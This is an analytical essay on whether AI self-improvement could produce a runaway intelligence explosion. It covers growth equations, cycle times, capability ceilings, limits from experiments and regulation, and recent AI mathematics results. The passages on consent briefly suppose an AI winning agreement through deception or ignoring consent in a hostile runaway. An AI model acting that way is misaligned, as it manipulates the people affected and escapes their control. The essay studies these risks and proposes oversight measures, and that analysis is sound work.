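Continuous equations also make it look normal for growth faster than exponential to reach infinity at a finite date. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) showed that this happens if dA/dt equals A raised to any power above 1, even 1.01. He also found exceptions, such as dA/dt = A(1 + log A), which stays finite like the A log A equation mentioned earlier. Ord suggests that AI research might follow a similar equation if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they learn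 a little from one another. He considers this plausible but only under a narrow range of conditions, since duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily push growth outside that range. With cycles of fixed length, though, growth is faster than exponential but finite at every date whenever the gain per cycle rises more than in proportion to A.

Whether growth is singular matters less than one might expect when judging a runaway scenario. The table compares four continuous equations, all scaled so that A initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year.

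| Equation | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years to a trillionfold gain | A becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| dA/dt ∝ A | 6.3 | 25.2 | never |
| dA/dt ∝ A^1.01 | 6.1 | 22.0 | 91 years |
| dA/dt ∝ A(1 + log A) | 1.9 | 3.1 | never |
| dA/dt ∝ A² | 0.9 | 0.9 | 11 months |

The logarithmic equation never becomes infinite, but it reaches a trillionfold gain almost nineteen years before the equation with the exponent 1.01 does. The latter becomes infinite in year 91, but if there is a ceiling at a trillionfold gain, growth stops before then.

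### The two conditions for singular growth

Ord then lets the cycles vary in length. He calls the length of the nth cycle Tₙ and the gain it adds ΔAₙ, and proves that growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … adds up to infinity

If the cycle times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite gain, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability can't exceed that total, even after infinitely many cycles. When both conditions hold, meaning the cycle times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many cycles finish before a fixed date and capability passes every finite level by then.

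The gains from each cycle can shrink and still add up to infinity. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do, though very slowly, whereas gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1. A singularity requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the cycle times must have a finite sum. Cycles of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would all fit within one year, but cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly to fit within any finite time.

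If cycles shrink too slowly, growth is not singular, however large the gains are. In one of Ord's examples, the cycles take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, and each multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. If A starts at 1, it goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after a little over two years it has 620 digits, but this growth is not singular. In his contrasting example, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n. That growth is singular, but capability takes about a hundred years to become infinite, and at year 50 it is only about 70 times its starting level.

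The theorem is about generation time, which is easy to confuse with doubling time. If the cycles in the A² example each last three months, the sixth raises A more than three-millionfold, so A doubles about every four days during that cycle. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero, but A never becomes infinite because each cycle still lasts three months. The estimates in earlier sections mostly use doubling times, and shrinking doubling times are a sign of faster-than-exponential growth but not of a singularity.

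### Solomonoff's example and what a floor does to it

Ord illustrates singular growth with a simplified version of an argument about computer hardware from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Suppose that AI does all the work of making computers faster, and that whenever computers double in speed, the AI researchers running on them do too. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, then a quarter, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point computers would be infinitely fast.

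The fortieth doubling in this series would take about a ten-thousandth of a second. Nobody can design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips that quickly, so a more realistic version sets a minimum doubling time. If the minimum is three months, the first four doublings take 3.75 years and the fifth takes three months, so computers are 32 times faster at the end of year four. After that, their speed doubles four times a year, which makes them 16 times faster each year.

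| Shortest possible doubling | Gain by the end of year 4 | Gain in each later year | Time to a trillionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | – | just under 4 years |
| About 23 days | 128-fold | 65,536-fold | about 6 years |
| 3 months | 32-fold | 16-fold | about 13 years |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 2-fold | 41 years |

Any minimum cycle time rules out the singularity, but only the one-year minimum makes the process slow. A runaway to vastly superhuman AI could therefore still happen despite Ord's result, if the remaining cycles were short and the limit on capability were high.

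In Solomonoff's own version, the cost of computing initially halves every four years. A growing share of computer scientists are machines, and the rate of progress is proportional to the size of the whole community. If each year's spending buys machines equal to all the human computer scientists at starting prices, his equations reach infinity after four to five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. He didn't take the infinity literally, but he thought that with a tenth of the spending, a scientific community a hundred times larger was very likely within the 11 years.

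Even that is optimistic about hardware. In his equations, the cost of computing halves every two weeks by the time the community has grown a hundredfold. The equations also leave out the rising difficulty of chip research. Solomonoff warned that the steady fall in costs had depended on replacing one technology with another, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and that only past performance suggested new ones would keep arriving.

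A weaker version of the loop can still make computing power infinite in a finite time. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) first assumed that computing speed rises exponentially with the world's knowledge. He called this "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. But computing power still became infinite when he assumed that it rises only with the square of knowledge. When he assumed that it rises in proportion to knowledge, growth was exponential.

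The theorem gives a similar result for machines that speed up their own development. Suppose the first generation takes two years. If the nth generation works n² times as fast as the first, infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years. If it works only n times as fast, there is no singularity. The speed therefore doesn't have to increase very quickly. A singularity is so implausible because the cycles have to keep shrinking forever.

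### How long the loops take

AI can improve AI through several loops, which Ord estimates take anywhere from seconds to decades. Improving scaffolding, the software and prompts around a model, is at the fast end. His example of a slow loop is developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology that prints the finest patterns on today's chips. The table's figures for post-training and chip design are rough guesses.

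| Loop | Length of one cycle | What could shorten it | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | seconds | little, as it is already fast | testing changes on long tasks |
| Post-training, including practice by trial and reward | probably weeks | more efficient training | practice tasks that last hours or days |
| Pretraining | about three months | using efficiency gains for speed | training steps that have to follow one another |
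| Chip design | probably a year or more | automated design and simulation | making and testing sample chips |
| Chip-making equipment | decades for a major advance | faster engineering and simulation | building precision machines and new factories |

Pretraining can probably be shortened more than any other loop that can produce a much better model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, explains how. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company would normally use the gain to train a more capable model in the same time. It could instead train an equally capable model in half the time. Ten such doublings would cut a 100-day run to a little over two hours, but the resulting model would be no better than before.

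Forethought finds that this trade-off slows the acceleration surprisingly little if training time is shortened gradually. On its central estimate, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Retraining raises that to six, because one extra doubling is needed to halve the training time. If a single doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the number to two, so it slows the fastest-accelerating scenarios by the largest proportion.

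The delay is longer if AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs still last 100 days. In one of Forethought's spreadsheet models, software efficiency becomes infinite after about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it. The 16 months falls to about 10 if the first run takes 30 days. Neither version includes Ord's obstacle, a minimum cycle time, because the spreadsheet trains one AI system continuously and assumes that each day's training immediately makes it a better researcher. Its estimates are useful for the early part of an explosion, but efficiency becomes infinite at the end because of that assumption.

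Shortening training may also be harder than the note's central case implies. A training run is a series of updates, each starting from the result of the previous one. A company can spread a single update over more chips, but only up to a point. Forethought says that if companies can't divide training among enough chips, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

Scaffolding can already be improved in cycles of seconds, but it probably has too little room for improvement. Ord thinks an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold, while the model inside stays the same, is very unlikely to take off. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives a hypothetical example of such a loop, in which a program that speeds up other programs works on its own code. It might become 20 per cent faster the first time and 3 per cent faster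 the second, and after a few more rounds it would find nothing left to change. The first two rounds together would make it about 24 per cent faster, and running the later rounds more quickly wouldn't add much to that.

Fast loops are likely to run out of improvements before slow ones. Once better scaffolding stops helping, progress depends on post-training, then on pretraining, and eventually on better chips and new ways to make them. The average cycle could therefore get longer as an explosion continues, even if AI shortens every individual loop. This would favour a short burst over a full runaway, unless the software loops alone can improve AI enough to make it vastly superhuman.

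### Where improvement could stop

The growth equations in earlier sections have no ceiling. Diminishing returns make each gain harder to achieve but never stop progress, which Ord considers an accident of the simple formulas. He lists six kinds of ceiling, some much higher than others.

Intelligence has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, would lose games whose rules favour the opponent, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system. How close people are to such limits depends on the task. Checkers, as Yampolskiy points out, has a known optimal solution, so extra intelligence cannot improve on it. AlphaGo Zero's results show that the best human Go players were well short of perfect. Nobody has a comparable test for AI research, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if human researchers were near the limit.

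A given amount of matter and energy can also support only so much intelligence. The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and spreading to others would be slow. An AI confined to one star system might therefore be less intelligent than one spanning the galaxy, but this limit would not stop it from greatly exceeding humans, whose brains use a minute fraction of the energy available near the Sun.

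The kind of hardware in use may set a lower ceiling, since even the best possible silicon chip could be far less efficient than physics allows. Programs on present chips already beat everyone at Go and solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, so this ceiling must be above human level for tasks of that kind, though how far above is unclear. Developers could raise it by switching to a new kind of hardware, but they would have to go through one of the slowest loops.

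The algorithms may have a similar limit, since even the best possible neural network might be much less intelligent than some other design that uses the same compute. The results in Go and mathematics put this limit above human level in some fields, but not necessarily in all. Byrnes thinks today's language models lack the core of human intelligence, in which case their limit is fairly close. Genewein and colleagues leave the question open. A new design could raise the limit, and unlike a new chip technology, it wouldn't need a new factory.

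Training data could keep AI below human level at particular skills. Ord points out that existing data lack much of what people know but can't put into words, as well as information about context. An AI system might reason very well about surgery and still lack a surgeon's sense of how much force to use. This gap probably matters little for finding more efficient algorithms, so software progress could still accelerate for a long time. It is a bigger problem for a full runaway, which requires AI to exceed people in nearly every field.

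An explosion could also stall early because of some weakness in the AI that started it. METR's NanoGPT agent, which nearly stopped finding improvements after a few thousand dollars of spending, shows on a small scale how this might look. Such a ceiling could be below human level or just above it, and it would be the easiest kind to overcome, since developers could start again with a better system.

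Different explosions could therefore end at different levels. Ord criticizes discussions that assume an explosion stops only at the limits of intelligence itself and then treat the resulting AI as all-knowing or perfectly rational. The two highest ceilings are good reason to believe that vastly superhuman AI is possible, but not that any particular process will reach it.

### The phases of an explosion

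Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly reach its minimum generation time before capability reaches its limit. It would begin with the exponential growth that human researchers already produce. As AI took over more of the work, the cycles would get shorter and growth would become faster than exponential. Once the cycles could get no shorter, growth would become exponential again, but at machine speed, and it would flatten out as capability neared its limit.

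For example, suppose that every cycle doubles efficiency, that the first cycle takes a year, and that each one is 10 per cent shorter than the last. With no minimum cycle length, efficiency would become infinite at year ten. With a minimum of three months, the cycles would stop shrinking after a little under eight years. Efficiency would by then have risen about 16,000-fold, and it would rise 16-fold a year from then on. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, efficiency would get close to it in about another year and a half. If it were a trillion times the starting level, as Forethought estimates for software, getting close would take more than another six years.

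There may be little warning before AI reaches the ceiling. Ord models the last phase as an S-shaped curve, on which the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling AI has already reached. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99 per cent of its maximum. At 50 per cent, when only one doubling remains, it is still half the maximum. People watching a steady rise therefore couldn't tell whether ten doublings remained or thirty.

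The steady exponential phase assumes that each cycle multiplies capability by the same factor, which Ord calls plausible. In the earlier growth equation, this requires a return to research of exactly 1. If the return is higher, the gain per cycle keeps increasing after the cycles reach their minimum length, and growth stays faster than exponential. If it is lower, growth slows as soon as the cycles reach that length. A return of 1 is close to the middle of the estimates, but they are far too uncertain to favour a steady phase over either alternative.

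### Telling one kind of growth from another

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari are much more optimistic about detecting a runaway. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), they propose that operators log capability and resources and measure how the rate of improvement changes as capability rises. They argue that a runaway is possible if the rate rises more than in proportion to capability, and impossible otherwise.

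Their mathematical result is sound for continuous growth, but it requires the relationship to hold at every higher level of capability, and no log covers those levels. Ord shows that all such tests have this problem, because whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the process, and faster growth in one stretch can offset slow growth in another. He would still count a more than proportional rise as some evidence for a singularity.

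The hardware example shows that past growth may be of little use in predicting future growth. Successive doublings in computer speed take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years with or without a three-month floor, so every measurement is identical for the first 3.75 years. Over the next three months, speed becomes infinite without the floor but doubles only once with it. Knowing how quickly a factory could switch to a new chip would therefore be more useful for predicting what comes next than having perfect records of computer speed.

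The choice of scale causes more confusion, as it does with chess ratings. If capability doubles every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year. Jafari and colleagues claim that their measure doesn't change when somebody rescales the benchmark results behind it. Ord's comparison suggests otherwise, because in this example the rate of improvement rises in proportion to capability on one scale and stays constant on the other. Whether growth becomes infinite in finite time depends less on the scale, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite at the same moment. But some scales can reach infinity without a corresponding rise in general ability.

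Jafari and colleagues make a stronger argument when they use limits on power, cooling and memory to rule out a singularity. A strict limit on electricity can guarantee that capability stays finite. But AI could still improve a thousandfold within such a limit, and people might find that just as hard to deal with as a singularity.

### Growth that people can't keep up with

Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third, and so on. Ord points out that this isn't singular growth. Even so, capability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year. Faster progress could cause trouble even if the curve kept its shape. If AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human-only rate. If efficiency triples every year with human researchers alone, it would then grow about 59,000-fold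 a year.

Solomonoff suggested that a scientific community a hundred times larger might produce a century of discoveries in one year, which for everybody else might be like seeing relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and digital computers all arrive together. He noted that countries had used nuclear energy badly even though they had decades to decide how to use it. He hoped that intelligent machines would explain each new technology and predict its social effects, and thought people would be foolish to use a technology that nobody could understand.

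Explanations from AI would help only if people had time to act on them. With the three-month floor, computers would become 256 times faster in the two years a government might need to pass a law. Ord adds that AI may speed up its own development more than it speeds up safety research or public debate. Larger jumps between successive models would also give society less chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems. He mentions possible responses, including limits on how much capability may rise in a month and compulsory pauses at certain levels.

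He also suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training on tasks with checkable answers. These figures could show whether cycles were still getting shorter, but not how much each cycle gains or where the ceiling is. If every cycle doubled efficiency, a minimum cycle length of three weeks would mean a gain of about 170,000-fold a year, compared with 16-fold for a minimum of three months.

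## Checking whether all intelligence-limited tasks would be solved

Runaway self-improvement could produce vastly superhuman AI and still leave many of the world's problems unsolved. The assumption that AI would solve every intelligence-limited task is meant to rule this out, but it can be read in a weak or a strong sense.

The weak reading of the assumption is nearly true by definition, but it leaves open whether curing Alzheimer's disease is an intelligence-limited task. The strong reading adds that most of the problems people care about are intelligence-limited, and that the explosion goes far enough to solve them. Anyone who expects a runaway to end disease or poverty has to assume both.

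To test the claim that all intelligence-limited problems would be solved, we can ask what the people working on a problem would still have to do if they immediately received perfect advice for free.

### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests a more careful version of this test, which asks how much extra intelligence helps with a task and on what timescale. This applies the economic idea of marginal return, which is how much one more unit of an input adds. For example, an air force with no spare planes gains little by hiring another pilot.

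Dario Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of an AI that is more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects its effect to fall somewhere between transforming the world within days and adding very little. He lists five things that would hold it back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints from people and their laws, and the laws of physics. He expects intelligence to find ways around more of these limits over time, though they may never disappear completely and some, such as physical laws, are absolute. He also thinks AI will probably improve itself, but with less effect than many people imagine, because these limits would restrict what the extra intelligence could do.

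Amodei calls the list a guess, and it doesn't include the size of each obstacle. A short calculation gives a rough estimate for some of them.

### Problems that barely respond to more computing

Suppose a company has 60 possible projects and wants the most profitable combination. Each project is either in or out, so there are 2^60 combinations, and every extra project doubles the number. If the company's computers can only just check them all, a million times more compute would let it handle about 80 projects, because 20 doublings multiply the number of combinations by about a million.

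Other problems respond much better. In each row of the table, today's computers can only just manage a problem of size 60.

| Steps needed for size n | Largest size with a million times more compute | Largest size with 10^21 times more |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 60,000 | about 2 trillion |
| n³ | 6,000 | 600 million |
| 1.1^n | 205 | 567 |
| 2^n | 80 | 130 |

The last column comes from a commenter on the online forum LessWrong, who complained that Amodei's essay ignores how far computing could grow. The commenter argued that if energy production rose by a factor of 10^15, roughly by capturing the Sun's whole output, and computers became a million times more efficient, scale alone might make a huge number of intractable problems tractable. The table supports this for problems in the first two rows. For exhaustive search, the two increases together add only 70 projects.

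A better method can achieve far more than better hardware. If the company found one that needed 1.1^n steps instead of 2^n, its current computers could handle 436 projects. Exhaustive search would need about 10^113 times more compute to handle that many. If such a method exists, the task is limited by intelligence after all.

Many problems probably have no fast method that solves every case exactly. A problem is NP-hard if such a method for it would also make it possible to quickly solve every problem whose answers a computer can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it. *Many common problems are NP-hard, and why that matters for AI* argues that some important, ordinary problems will therefore remain hard. But *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that these results have no practical bearing on the limits of AI,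 because they concern only exact methods that work in every case.

People rarely need a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem exactly. A delivery firm will accept a route 2 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. Protein folding is NP-hard in simple mathematical versions, yet DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of natural proteins well enough to have won its creators a Nobel Prize. Evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably, so natural proteins are not the worst cases. A commenter discussing *Complexity No Bar to AI* replied that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty if it measures how hard it is to find an approximate answer to a typical case. That seems the most useful version of the argument, and under it many NP-hard problems are still partly solvable.

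Approximation doesn't help with problems that need an exact answer. A modern cipher may use a 128-bit key, for example, and a key that is nearly right won't decrypt the message. A machine that tried 10^21 keys a second would need about 11 billion years to try them all. An AI might still find a flaw in the cipher or trick somebody into revealing the key, but it couldn't break the cipher by trying every key.

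Some problems cannot be solved with any amount of computing. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a tester existed, an engineer could write a program that ran the tester on its own code and then did the opposite of what the tester predicted, so the tester would be wrong. The proof applies to any AI that runs on a computer, but it rules out few things people want. Engineers need to know only whether their own programs stop, and they can write those programs in a form that is easy to check.

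### How far ahead anyone can predict

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double at a steady rate, then:

useful forecast = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

Suppose that errors double every day and that the starting error is a thousandth of what the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast is then useful for about 10 days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would extend it to 20 days, and measurements a million times more precise to 30. Faster computers would extend it only if the calculation itself was causing some of the error. Amodei gives the example of three bodies that attract one another by gravity. He says that even an incredibly powerful AI could in general predict their paths only slightly further ahead than people can now.

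Some critics conclude that such limits apply to intelligence itself. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) answers two of them, Neil Lawrence and Monica Anderson. Lawrence argued that uncertainty accumulates so fast that more computing power eventually stops helping, which limits anyone's ability to make intelligent decisions. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them.

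His best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch before a certain date. The most accurate volunteers, called superforecasters, did better than professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. Their predictions 300 days ahead were more accurate than other volunteers' predictions 100 days ahead. If chaos had been what limited the other volunteers, predicting three times as far ahead would have required far more precise information. The superforecasters did it with public information and better thinking, so most people were well short of the limit on these questions.

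Forecasters in the tournament predicted events months away. An earlier fifteen-year study found that experts were no better at long-range political forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala cites, concluded that such long-range forecasting was impossible. They argued that nobody could have forecast the twentieth century, because it depended on whether the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao were male.

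Sotala also uses research on human expertise to suggest where AI could improve. Experts become good when their field has stable patterns and gives them quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters have both. Stockbrokers and parole officers mostly don't, so experience does little to improve their judgement. People can consider only about three causes and six steps when they imagine how a situation will develop, while computer models already handle thousands of variables. More memory and faster practice should help AI a lot in fields with stable patterns, but they can't create patterns where there are none. A field can become more predictable, however. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories and instruments.

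Among people, extra intelligence seems to remain useful even near the top of the human range. Sotala cites a long study of gifted American children in which 3.8 per cent of those in the lowest quarter of the top 1 per cent later earned a patent, compared with 7.5 per cent of those in the highest quarter and 19 per cent of a group selected as one in 10,000. Some of the difference may come from better schools and jobs, and the study did not test minds beyond the human range.

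People can also manage without a forecast. A pilot can't predict every gust but can correct course after each one. Sotala similarly argues that an AI wouldn't need a plan for every possibility if it could react to events better than its opponents. He concludes that AI might become a dominant actor within days or weeks, because he found no practical minimum for how long it would take. But failing to find a minimum is weak evidence that the time would be short, especially when the work involves experiments.

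### Facts that somebody has to collect

Amodei points out that particle physicists already have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a bigger particle accelerator sooner.

Better reasoning can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed to answer a question, but only to a limit. Suppose there are 1,024 rival theories, exactly one is true, and every experiment answers one yes-or-no question. A researcher who tests the theories one by one may need 1,023 experiments. A perfect researcher, who chooses each experiment to rule out half of the remaining theories, needs 10, or about a hundredth as many. No amount of intelligence can guarantee an answer with nine. An instrument that could distinguish 32 results instead of two would reduce the number to two experiments.

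The time required depends on whether the experiments have to follow one another. If each takes a year, ten experiments planned in advance can run at the same time and give the answer after one year, but they take ten years if each design depends on the previous result. These figures are optimistic, because real experiments rarely divide the theories so evenly and those with noisy results have to be repeated.

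Some people think an AI could skip most experiments. A commenter on *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a LessWrong post about Amodei, argued that further experiments mainly save computation, because the known laws of physics fit on a postcard. Others replied that the laws describe how things change but not what exists to begin with, so even an AI with unlimited computing power would have to know what a dog is before it could say anything useful about dogs. The first commenter agreed that simulating whole bodies from basic physics would be impractical, but still expected a superintelligence to need far fewer experiments than people do. The example of the 1,024 theories suggests this is possible, though it can't show how wasteful human researchers are in practice.

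Another way to avoid experiments is to learn from existing records. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argues that knowledge requires slow interaction with the world. Sotala replies that chess players spend more time studying published games than playing opponents, and that an AI could likewise test its predictions against recorded conversations or scientific papers. He considers mathematics and software security good candidates for this kind of learning, but accepts that physics would probably need new experiments. The same must be true of much of medicine, because nobody has a record of what an untried molecule does in a human body.

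### How much faster biology could go

Amodei, a former biologist, expects powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. He thinks people could make such discoveries at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

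Amodei's main example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that researchers now use to edit genes. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for people to realise that it could serve as a general gene-editing tool. For much of that time, the lack of an idea was apparently what held them back. He adds that the same few people often make several major discoveries, and that many successful projects began with little money.

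This is reasonable evidence that good ideas are scarce in biology, but it is drawn from successes. In hindsight, people can usually find an earlier date when someone might have made a famous discovery, but they easily forget the ideas that sounded equally good and failed in the laboratory. Repeated success may also partly reflect the staff and equipment that a famous scientist attracts.

Amodei is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both would be roughly a hundredfold speed-up, but he distinguishes them because a fixed delay limits how soon the first results appear, not how many can appear at once. If a discovery requires a chain of experiments that takes four years, no amount of intelligence can deliver it in one. But an AI could run a thousand such chains in parallel and have all the results after four years.

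Some LessWrong commenters on his essay found this too cautious. One argued that human-like robots would speed up laboratory work at least tenfold. Another argued that nobody could be confident about the bottlenecks, because AI would put more thought into each of them than civilisation has ever given to any topic. Robots would certainly help with work that is delayed until a person can do it, but they wouldn't make cells divide faster. To speed up experiments that depend on cell growth, researchers would have to find faster-growing cells, a good simulation or a different question whose answer gave the same information.

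### One vaccine, from genetic code to patients

Moderna's COVID vaccine was one of the fastest ever developed. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and the American regulator authorised the vaccine 342 days later.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the vaccine's genetic sequence | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making and checking the first doses | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
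| Early human trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the application | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| Regulator's review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

If choosing the sequence had taken no time, patients would have got the vaccine two days sooner. If the regulator's review also counts as thinking, instant thinking would have saved 20 days, or about 6 per cent of the total. People also planned and analysed during the other stages. Even if this held everything else up for a quarter of the time in those stages, removing that delay as well as the 20 days would have made the whole process only about 1.4 times as fast.

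The design took two days because scientists had already done most of the thinking during years of learning how to make vaccines of this type and studying related viruses. An AI that had worked this out ten years earlier would have saved far more time than one that joined the project in January 2020.

Amodei says that vaccines of this type took nine months to approve and that regulators arguably should have needed only about two. The nine months fits the time from Moderna's first human trial to authorisation. If that stage had taken two months, the whole process would have taken around 125 days, less than half the actual time. But most of the time saved would depend on officials agreeing to act on less evidence, and better thinking alone can't make that happen.

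Ordinary drugs take longer to test, partly because many of them barely work. Amodei notes that the average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect. With the usual statistical settings, a drug that improves a measurement by a fifth of a standard deviation needs about 400 people in each group, while a drug with three times that effect needs about 45. By designing more effective drugs, AI could therefore greatly reduce the time spent finding patients.

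Even with very capable AI, a drug meant to prevent illness ten years from now needs ten years of follow-up, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result. Amodei thinks such signs may be what research on ageing needs most, and he warns that people might double the human lifespan without being able to confirm it for a long time. He thinks medicine could be transformed in 5 to 10 years if each drug takes about a year and a few attempts are needed. At that rate, five attempts in a row would take five years, but they would take twenty if each one needed a four-year trial.

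### When people have to agree

Trial volunteers have to give their consent, legislators have to change laws, and patients have to take the medicine. Amodei says nuclear power and supersonic flight worked but achieved much less than they might have because of regulation or misplaced fear. A very intelligent AI might be extremely persuasive, but agreement it got through deception wouldn't be consent. Some aims also conflict. If two families each want the same house to themselves, an adviser may find a good compromise but can't give both what they want.

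Amodei treats some of this delay as a choice. In an interview quoted under *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he says AI might go to Mars, build automated factories and create its own society if it didn't have to care about people. But he wants it to improve human society, which can change only so fast humanely. An AI that ignored consent wouldn't be bound by this limit, so the limit offers no protection against a hostile runaway.

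Another commenter on the post divided possible disagreements with Amodei into three questions: how intelligent AI can become, how hard it is for something very intelligent to change the world, and whether AI would have the means to make radical changes or would agree to hold back. The commenter suspected that Amodei and his critics differ mostly on the second. The vaccine example supports Amodei on this point for medicine, at least over a few years. It is much less relevant to mathematics or programming, where almost nothing has to happen outside a computer.

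### Perfect scores without general ability

The strong reading also requires the explosion to extend to every ability that these tasks involve. A measure of AI progress could go to infinity without this happening. Ord shows this with a standard engineering measure, the average time between failures. An AI that makes a mistake once in every 100 steps averages 100 steps between failures. At one mistake in 1,000 steps the average is 1,000, and with no mistakes it is infinite, although the share of correct steps has risen only from 99 to 100 per cent.

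Ord compares this to an episode in physics. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole in which some quantities became infinite at the outer boundary. Decades later, physicists showed that the infinity came from the coordinates he had used and that nothing infinite happens at the boundary.

METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures. If the horizon became infinite, AI could do the kind of computer work METR tests perfectly and for any length of time. The AI might still be unable to learn continually, learn from a few examples or think creatively, because the tests don't measure these skills. Another AI might solve much harder problems of the same kind with far less compute.

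Ord makes a similar point about unlimited computing power. Much of the recent progress in AI came from practice on tasks that a program can grade automatically. Where no program can grade the answers, performance might level off however much compute developers add. AI could then remain worse than people at some kinds of work even if efficiency increased without limit.

### When research skill grows and other skills don't

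Cunningham and colleagues express the same possibility as a condition on growth, using their distinction between narrow skills, which improve algorithms, and the broad ones that the wider economy uses. Suppose that when efficiency is 1 per cent higher, AI adds to it S per cent faster. Progress in efficiency accelerates if S is above 1. For broad skills to accelerate as well, the condition is:

S + (percentage change in pass-through when efficiency rises by 1 per cent) > 1

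Pass-through is the percentage by which broad skill rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. As an illustration, if S is 1.2 and pass-through falls by 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency, the sum is 0.9, so broad skill grows more and more slowly while efficiency grows faster and faster. Once efficiency has risen a thousandfold, it is growing about four times as fast as at the start, but each 1 per cent gain adds only about an eighth as much to broad skill, which is therefore growing half as fast as at the start. In a calculation that doesn't separate the two kinds of skill, Cunningham and colleagues argue that the evidence points to almost no change in pass-through. If the same is true of broad skill, it would accelerate along with efficiency.

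They still consider it plausible that the two could diverge, because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while other practical fields may lack the data that AI would need. They also call their clean division between the two kinds of skill a strong simplification. Faster progress on tasks with easily checked answers would probably cover much of programming and mathematics, and might eventually spread to other fields. Even if it didn't spread, it could solve a great many intelligence-limited tasks, though not those that depend on judgement that no program can check.

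### Open problems that AI has worked on in 2026

Mathematics should be one of the first fields to show such an acceleration. According to QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra has solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. But people already knew the answers to those problems, so open questions are a better test.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts alongside *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They came from the unreleased model that produced the proof about fluid flow OpenAI put forward in September. The Next Web reported that one result is about where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, can't equal zero. Another proves the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for one special family of shapes.

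Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A successful check makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, that the result is new and that it matters. OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors, and outside mathematicians had little time to read them in the first day after publication. The collection is therefore strong evidence that AI can produce many correct proofs, but its value to mathematics remains uncertain.

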